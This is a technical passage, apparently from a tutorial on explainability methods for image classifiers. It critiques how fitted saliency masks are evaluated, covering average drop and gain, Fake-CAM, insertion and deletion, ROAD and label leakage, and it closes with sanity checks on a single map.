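For two masks of equal size, an overlap of 0.617 means they share about 76% of their pixels, and 0.127 means about 23%. Changing the network therefore changed the region far more than changing the seed did, whichever output the mask preserved.

The masks for ConvNeXt-Tiny and ViT-S differ, and Trędowicz and colleagues infer that the two architectures rely on different evidence for the same prediction. The interpolation test, which also scored each network's masks on the other network, makes this inference doubtful. On ViT-S, the top tenth of the pixels chosen for ConvNeXt-Tiny gave the target class an average probability of 60.3%, compared with 58.8% for those chosen for ViT-S itself.

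So the transformer could use the other network's pixels at least as well as its own. When a picture has many sufficient regions, two fits can select different ones even if both networks would accept either. The traffic was less equal in the other direction. ConvNeXt-Tiny reached 67.7% with its own pixels and 53.6% with those chosen for the transformer, which suggests that it does depend on some details that the transformer can do without. (The top tenth is also several times larger than the fitted regions, so the test includes many pixels that the masks mostly hid.)

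Two SEAMS fits with the same loss, network and photograph but different seeds disagree on about a quarter of their pixels. If a raising map and a preserving map of one photograph differ by that much, the random crops and fills alone may account for the difference. Attributing it to the objective requires several fits of each kind, with less overlap between the two kinds than within either.

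## Testing a fitted map

The final loss of a fit shows how well the optimiser minimised that loss, but a low loss doesn't establish that the map is good, so researchers score maps with separate tests. Most of these tests use a masked image and a class probability, as the losses do. A test that resembles one method's loss will tend to give that method better scores.

### Average drop, increase and gain

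Three common scores multiply the image by the map and compare the class probability on the result, p, with the probability on the original image, p₀. Torres Figueroa gives these formulas for one image:

- drop: max(0, p₀ − p) / p₀
- increase: 1 if p is above p₀, otherwise 0
- gain: max(0, p − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

Average drop, average increase and average gain are averages over many images, usually given as percentages. A good map is supposed to have a low drop and a high increase and gain.

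In the earlier example, the probability falls from 0.8756 to 0.7442, which is a drop of 15% and scores zero on the other two measures. If the probability instead rises from 0.8756 to 0.95, the drop is zero and the gain is 0.0744/0.1244, or 60% of the distance from 0.8756 to 1.

The denominators need checking because sources differ on them. Sicre's slides give the gain formula with p₀ as the denominator, which would change the 60% to 8.5%. Both sets of slides list the same results, such as a gain of 18.0% for Opti-CAM on ViT-B, so one formula must be a misprint, probably Sicre's, since dividing by p₀ would allow gains above 100%. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives the drop formula with p as the denominator, which would change the 15% to 18%.

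Even with the right denominators, the percentages can make small changes look large. A rise from 0.99 to 0.995 counts as a 50% gain, and a fall from 0.01 to 0.005 counts as a 50% drop.

A map that preserves the probability exactly scores zero on all three measures. That is the best possible drop and the worst possible increase and gain, so the last two reward raising the target score. The four-region photograph of the dog and cat shows what this means for particular masks:

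| Region kept | Dog probability | Drop | Increase | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.731 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grass | 0.731 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Face, grass | 0.993 | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| Face, body, grass | 0.999 | 0% | 100% | nearly 100% |

The face and grass come from a fit that preserved the dog logit, but they still produce almost the full gain because hiding the cat raised the probability. A high gain therefore doesn't prove that a method was designed to raise the score.

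### Fake-CAM

In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues built a deliberately useless map to show how easy it is to do well on the drop and increase metrics. Their Fake-CAM is 1 everywhere except in the top-left corner, where it is 0. It is the same for any class and any classifier.

With a ResNet-50 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, Fake-CAM had an average drop of 0.4% and an average increase of 47.5%. Score-CAM, the best real method in the comparison, had an average drop of 8.6% and an average increase of 46.0%.

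Any map that hides almost nothing should have an increase close to 50%, because a tiny change to an image should raise the probability about as often as it lowers it. An increase of 45% is therefore very weak evidence in favor of a fitted map.

Zhang and colleagues proposed average gain because of this loophole. It measures the size of a rise as well as its direction, and Fake-CAM's gain on a ResNet-50 is only 1.6%. But a map that preserved the probability exactly with 2% of the image would have a gain of zero, so the test must also measure area to distinguish an excellent preserving map from a useless one.

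Poppi and colleagues did include area, in a combined score called ADCC. It is the harmonic mean of three numbers:

ADCC = 3 / (1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − drop))

Complexity is the average brightness of the map. Coherency is the correlation between the map and a second map computed from the masked image. ADCC is a harmonic mean, and one of its terms is 100% minus complexity. A harmonic mean is close to zero if any of its terms is. Fake-CAM's complexity is almost 100%, so its ADCC is practically zero.

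An uninformative map can also score well on ADCC. Domeniconi and colleagues tested a map they call HalfCAM, which is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1. Masking an image with it reduces the contrast but leaves the picture easy to recognise. HalfCAM has a coherency of 1 and a complexity of 0.5, so if the drop were 10%, its ADCC would be 3/(1 + 2 + 1.11), or 0.73. The real methods in Poppi and colleagues' ResNet-50 comparison scored between 0.75 and 0.78. On 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, HalfCAM's drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real methods.

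### Insertion and deletion

The iGOS++ comparison uses two scores, deletion and insertion, which use the map only to rank the pixels. Deletion removes pixels from the image, most salient first, and insertion restores them to a blurred image in the same order. Each score is the area under the resulting curve of class probability, where lower is better for deletion and higher is better for insertion.

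These tests give a less flattering picture of Opti-CAM than drop, increase and gain do. Zhang and colleagues report these percentages for a ResNet-50:

| Method | Drop | Increase | Gain | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opti-CAM | 1.5 | 92.8 | 68.8 | 62.0 | 19.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 12.2 | 44.4 | 17.6 | 66.3 | 14.7 |
| Extremal perturbations | 38.1 | 22.5 | 9.5 | 70.7 | 15.0 |
| Fake-CAM | 0.8 | 46.0 | 1.6 | 50.7 | 28.1 |

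Opti-CAM clearly has the best increase and gain scores, and the lowest drop among the real methods. It does worse than Grad-CAM on both insertion and deletion. Increase, gain and drop are, in Sicre's words, "aligned with our optimization objective", so good scores on them show that the optimisation worked but can't show that Opti-CAM explains the classifier better than Grad-CAM does.

One of the two objections Zhang and colleagues raise to insertion and deletion is that half-erased images are unlike anything in the training data. That's true, but it's also true of a photograph multiplied by a soft map, so the objection applies to average drop as well.

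The other explanation is that these tests favour small, compact maps, while Opti-CAM's maps are, as Zhang and colleagues put it in a short talk, "more spread out". Squaring every value of a map makes it look more compact but doesn't change the order of the pixels, so both scores stay the same. Any disadvantage must therefore come from Opti-CAM's ranking of the pixels, which may place blocks of background ahead of parts of the object. On VGG16, however, Opti-CAM's deletion score was 11.0, slightly better than Grad-CAM's 11.6, although its insertion score was again lower.

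These tests often rank methods differently. In *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024) compared eight methods on a ResNet-50. Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score, 0.059, and an average drop of 97%. RISE, which builds a map from many randomly masked copies of the image, had a much worse deletion score, 0.134, but an average drop of only 14%. They found that a map's sparsity can greatly affect its scores. Integrated Gradients gives a speckled map that is dark nearly everywhere, so multiplying the image by it probably leaves little to recognise, while starting deletion with the speckled pixels quickly ruins the image.

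Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Grad-CAM's insertion score on a ResNet-50 is 66.3 in Zhang and colleagues' results, 61.6 in Vandersmissen and Oramas's and 48.5 in Poppi and colleagues'. Its average drop is 12.2%, 15.0% and 33.0%, respectively. The method and the type of network are the same, so the differences must come from the images, the preprocessing or the details of the test.

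Insertion also favours maps that raise the target score over maps that preserve the original prediction. In the four-region photograph, uncovering the face, body, grass and cat in that order takes the dog probability from 0.5, with only the fill visible, to 0.982, 0.998, 0.999 and finally 0.731. The area under this curve is 0.90. If the probability went to 0.731 at the first step and stayed there, which is perfect preservation, the area would be 0.70. A fairer test for a preserving map would average the distance |p − p₀| along the curve, which also penalises overshooting.

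### ROAD

Both the fill and the shape of the erased area can reveal information about the class. ROAD, short for Remove and Debias, tries to prevent this by filling each missing pixel from its neighbours and adding a little noise. For example, suppose two pixels in a row are missing between a pixel of brightness 100 and one of 40. Before noise is added, each missing pixel must equal the average of its two neighbours, which gives 80 and 60. ROAD solves the same kind of equations for the whole image, which makes the outline of the erased area much harder to detect.

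The test can remove the most relevant pixels first or the least relevant first. If the map is good, the probability should fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. Domeniconi and colleagues subtract the first result from the second and average the difference over removals of 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the pixels. Fake-CAM and HalfCAM get low scores on this version, so the researchers replace average drop with ROAD in the ADCC formula and call the result ARCC.

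One test of which scores to trust used a synthetic dataset of simple shapes on pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds are the same for every class, so only the shape identifies the class. The test compared each score with the map's similarity to the shape's true outline. ARCC agreed most closely with that similarity, and average drop agreed least. On a second synthetic dataset, of birds with removable parts, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well, and average drop was again last.

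This is good evidence against average drop, but the standard of comparison doesn't suit every fitted map. A classifier may recognise a triangle from one corner. A mask that kept only that corner, a quarter of the triangle's area, would correctly show what is sufficient for recognition, but its cosine similarity to the full triangle would be 0.5.

The interpolation tests that compared SEAMS with iGOS++ and extremal perturbations earlier were ROAD tests. Trędowicz and colleagues also tested other methods, kept the top 20% of the pixels, and removed the least relevant pixels first. On ViT-B/16, the results in per cent were:

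| Method | Top 10% kept | Top 20% kept | Least relevant removed first | Most relevant removed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 74.2 | 80.2 | 80.2 | 39.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.0 | 75.3 | 83.1 | 51.2 |
| iGOS++ | 42.8 | 67.5 | 76.2 | 27.4 |
| LeGrad | 26.0 | 53.4 | 71.3 | 23.2 |
| Extremal perturbations | 23.7 | 47.7 | 70.4 | 44.4 |

Lower is better in the last column and higher in the others. The last two columns are averages over the whole removal.

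SEAMS leads iGOS++ by 31 percentage points when a tenth of the pixels remain and by 13 when a fifth remain, but Integrated Gradients overtakes SEAMS when the whole range is counted. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that the pixels Integrated Gradients ranks lowest are evidence against the class, so removing them first lifts the probability above its original value, while the SEAMS curve reaches that value and stays flat. The bias towards raising the score therefore appears in real data too. LeGrad, a gradient-based method, comes close to last on keeping and first on removing.

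The first column resembles the SEAMS objective, since both depend on whether a small set of pixels sustains the class probability, although only SEAMS penalises overshooting. The two are similar enough that the 31 points shouldn't count as neutral evidence, particularly as the same network was used to fit and score the masks. Trędowicz and colleagues themselves call scoring on the same network "circular".

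ROAD also favours scattered pixels, as the random pixels on ConvNeXt-Tiny showed. On ViT-S/16, a random tenth of the pixels gave the target class an average probability of 51.6%, only seven percentage points below the SEAMS masks fitted on that network, while a solid box in the centre gave 13.5%. This probably hurts extremal perturbations and helps SEAMS, because only extremal perturbations have to use smooth masks.

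The test keeps a fixed tenth of the image, which helps to explain why SEAMS scored higher after 50 steps (79.6%) than after 500 (73.1%). After 50 steps the budget is still around 17% of the image, more than the test keeps. By 500 steps it can be far below a tenth, so most of the pixels the test keeps come from the part the mask hides, where their order means little. On another test, which greys out the least relevant pixels first, the score rose from 64.9 to 68.3 between 50 and 500 steps.

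The paper calls that other test pixel deletion and treats a higher score as better, although elsewhere it uses a deletion score where lower is better. It can be unclear which direction is better in other tests too. In one, an attacker could alter only the top 5% of pixels. On ViT-B/16, the attack succeeded on 85% of images when SEAMS chose the pixels and on 99% when Integrated Gradients did. The paper counts the lower rate in favour of SEAMS, as a sign of stability. But if the prediction depends on the chosen pixels, changing them should change it, so the lower rate could equally mean that SEAMS chose pixels that matter less.

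### Label leakage

Fitting a mask for "dog" requires choosing that class in advance, and the mask can then reveal the choice to whoever looks at the result. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) call this label leakage in *Don't be fooled*.

A map fitted to raise one class's score can hide the evidence for another class. The classifier gave the whole four-region photograph a probability of 0.731 for "dog" and 0.269 for "cat". A fit that raises the dog logit hides the cat, and the dog probability rises to 0.999. A fit that raises the cat logit shows only the cat, and the cat probability rises to 0.998. A reader who saw only one of these maps would think the classifier was nearly certain about the photograph.

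In a example from Jethani and colleagues, a model predicts a 55% chance that a hospital patient will be readmitted, partly from a note that the patient "denies chest pain". A map that leaves out "denies" might make the chance look like 80%.

They prove that a map computed for the true label can make that label more predictable, on average, than the complete input does. A map that depends only on the input can't. The reason is that for one picture, the average log-probability of the correct label is

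Σⱼ pⱼ⁰ log qⱼ

where pⱼ⁰ is the true chance of class j given the whole picture and qⱼ is the probability after masking. This sum is largest when q equals p⁰. If 73.1% of pictures like this one really have the label "dog", keeping the original probabilities gives an average of −0.58. Showing 0.999 for "dog" gives −1.88, because it is disastrously wrong for the other 27%.

Using the predicted class instead of the true class removes the leak on average, but a single map can still make the predicted class look too likely. This matters for fitted maps because people usually look at them one at a time.

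The label can also leak through the shape of the mask. A trained masker could reveal one corner pixel for "dog" and another for "cat". A classifier trained on those masked images could then predict the label from the pixel's position alone. Jethani and colleagues credit this observation to earlier work from 2021. A frozen classifier has never learned such a code, so a fitted mask has to rely on patterns the classifier already responds to, as in the experiment where masks on a black image produced every class.

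One response to label leakage is to match the whole output distribution. Jethani and colleagues built two such methods, which they call distribution-aware. Both score a set of features by the KL divergence between the prediction from those features and the prediction from the full input. They tested the methods on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge notes. When maps for the true label were used to choose the features, the subsets chosen by many older methods predicted the label better than the complete input did, while those chosen by the new methods generally didn't.

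When the older methods had to use the predicted label, distribution-aware methods had a less clear advantage. They scored best on the heart recordings and retinal photographs, but older methods scored best on the discharge notes. Their lead over Grad-CAM on the heart recordings, −0.068 against −0.069, was well within the uncertainty.

For a fitted mask, the equivalent is the KL preserving loss. It prevents the overconfidence but not every misleading map, since the lone patch of grass matches the original distribution perfectly. It also gives one map for the whole prediction, so it doesn't suit someone who wants to know which evidence supports one particular class. Jethani and colleagues accept class-specific maps for that purpose, such as finding the parts of molecules that make a model predict the molecules will stop bacteria from growing. For individual predictions, they recommend looking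 at the maps for all the other classes too, but concede that this may be more than people can manage.

### Checks on a fitted map

Benchmark averages don't show whether the map for a single photograph is reliable. Four checks can catch some unreliable maps, and it makes sense to start with the one most likely to show that the whole setup is unusable.

One test is to fit a mask to a class that isn't in the photograph, keeping the photograph, fill and penalties the same. The classifier's least likely class is a good choice, because a random one might be closely related to something in the picture. If a fit that raises the target score gives the absent class a high probability, the mask can create evidence that isn't in the photograph, and the map for the real class may contain such evidence too. Without safeguards, Wagner and colleagues' fits failed this test on every photograph.

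A preserving fit passes too easily, usually with an empty mask. A harder version replaces the original probability with an invented target, such as

L = (p − 0.9)² + area cost

The fit should then fail to get close to 0.9. If it succeeds, the same mask could also use an artefact to match a genuine probability of 0.9. The area penalty has to be low enough that reaching 0.9 would reduce the total loss. Otherwise, the penalty alone will keep the mask empty.

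Randomising a classifier's weights tests whether a saliency map depends on what the classifier learned. A map that stays the same must come from the image or the fitting procedure. Trędowicz and colleagues replaced every weight with a random one and fitted new masks to 100 images. The overlap with the original masks was 0.042, compared with 0.52 to 0.62 between masks from different seeds on the trained networks.

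How close 0.042 is to chance depends on the size of the masks. Two unrelated masks that each cover a fraction a of the image overlap by about a/(2 − a), which is 0.010 for 2% coverage and 0.042 for 8%.

An untrained network may spread its probability almost evenly over 1,000 classes, about 0.001 each. An objective that preserves such a small probability needs practically no pixels, and an empty mask overlaps with nothing, so the check would succeed without testing much. Preserving the embedding is safer, and comparing the masks without a threshold also helps. Compared this way, the SEAMS masks for trained and random networks had a correlation of 0.278, versus 0.83 to 0.87 between seeds. Some resemblance remained, perhaps because both fits respond to the same edges in the photograph, but most of the map depended on what the network had learned.

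One way to test a fitted map is to repeat the fit with a different seed, which changes the random crops, fills and starting values. SEAMS masks from different seeds disagree on about a quarter of their pixels, so a detail that appears in only one run is not very trustworthy. For their benchmark, Trędowicz and colleagues used the median of three nearly black-and-white masks, which keeps the pixels that appear in at least two of the masks.

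The median mask needs its own test. If a photograph has three strawberries, any one of which is enough for the prediction, and each of three fits keeps a different one, the median is empty even though all three masks are correct. Showing the separate masks is better for scenes like this. A method with no random steps returns the same map every time, even if it is unstable, so testing its stability requires varying the starting mask or shifting the photograph slightly.

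**The signed change in score**, p − p₀, is worth reporting because it records both rises and falls. Average drop counts every rise as zero, and average gain counts every fall as zero. For the two examples at the start of this section, the signed change is −0.131 and +0.074. A fall means that the visible region and its fill are not quite enough to preserve the original score. A rise means that the mask hid evidence against the class, or that the fill or an artefact added evidence for it. The change should be near zero for a preserving fit and will usually be positive for a raising fit.

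Positive and negative differences can cancel out when averaged over many images. If one probability falls by 0.2 and another rises by 0.2, the mean difference is zero although neither prediction was preserved, so an evaluation should also report the mean absolute difference. It should also report the share of the image kept, because otherwise Fake-CAM would look like a perfect preserving map.

The difference in the logit cannot replace the difference in probability. For the face and grass, the logit difference is zero, although the dog probability rises by 0.26.
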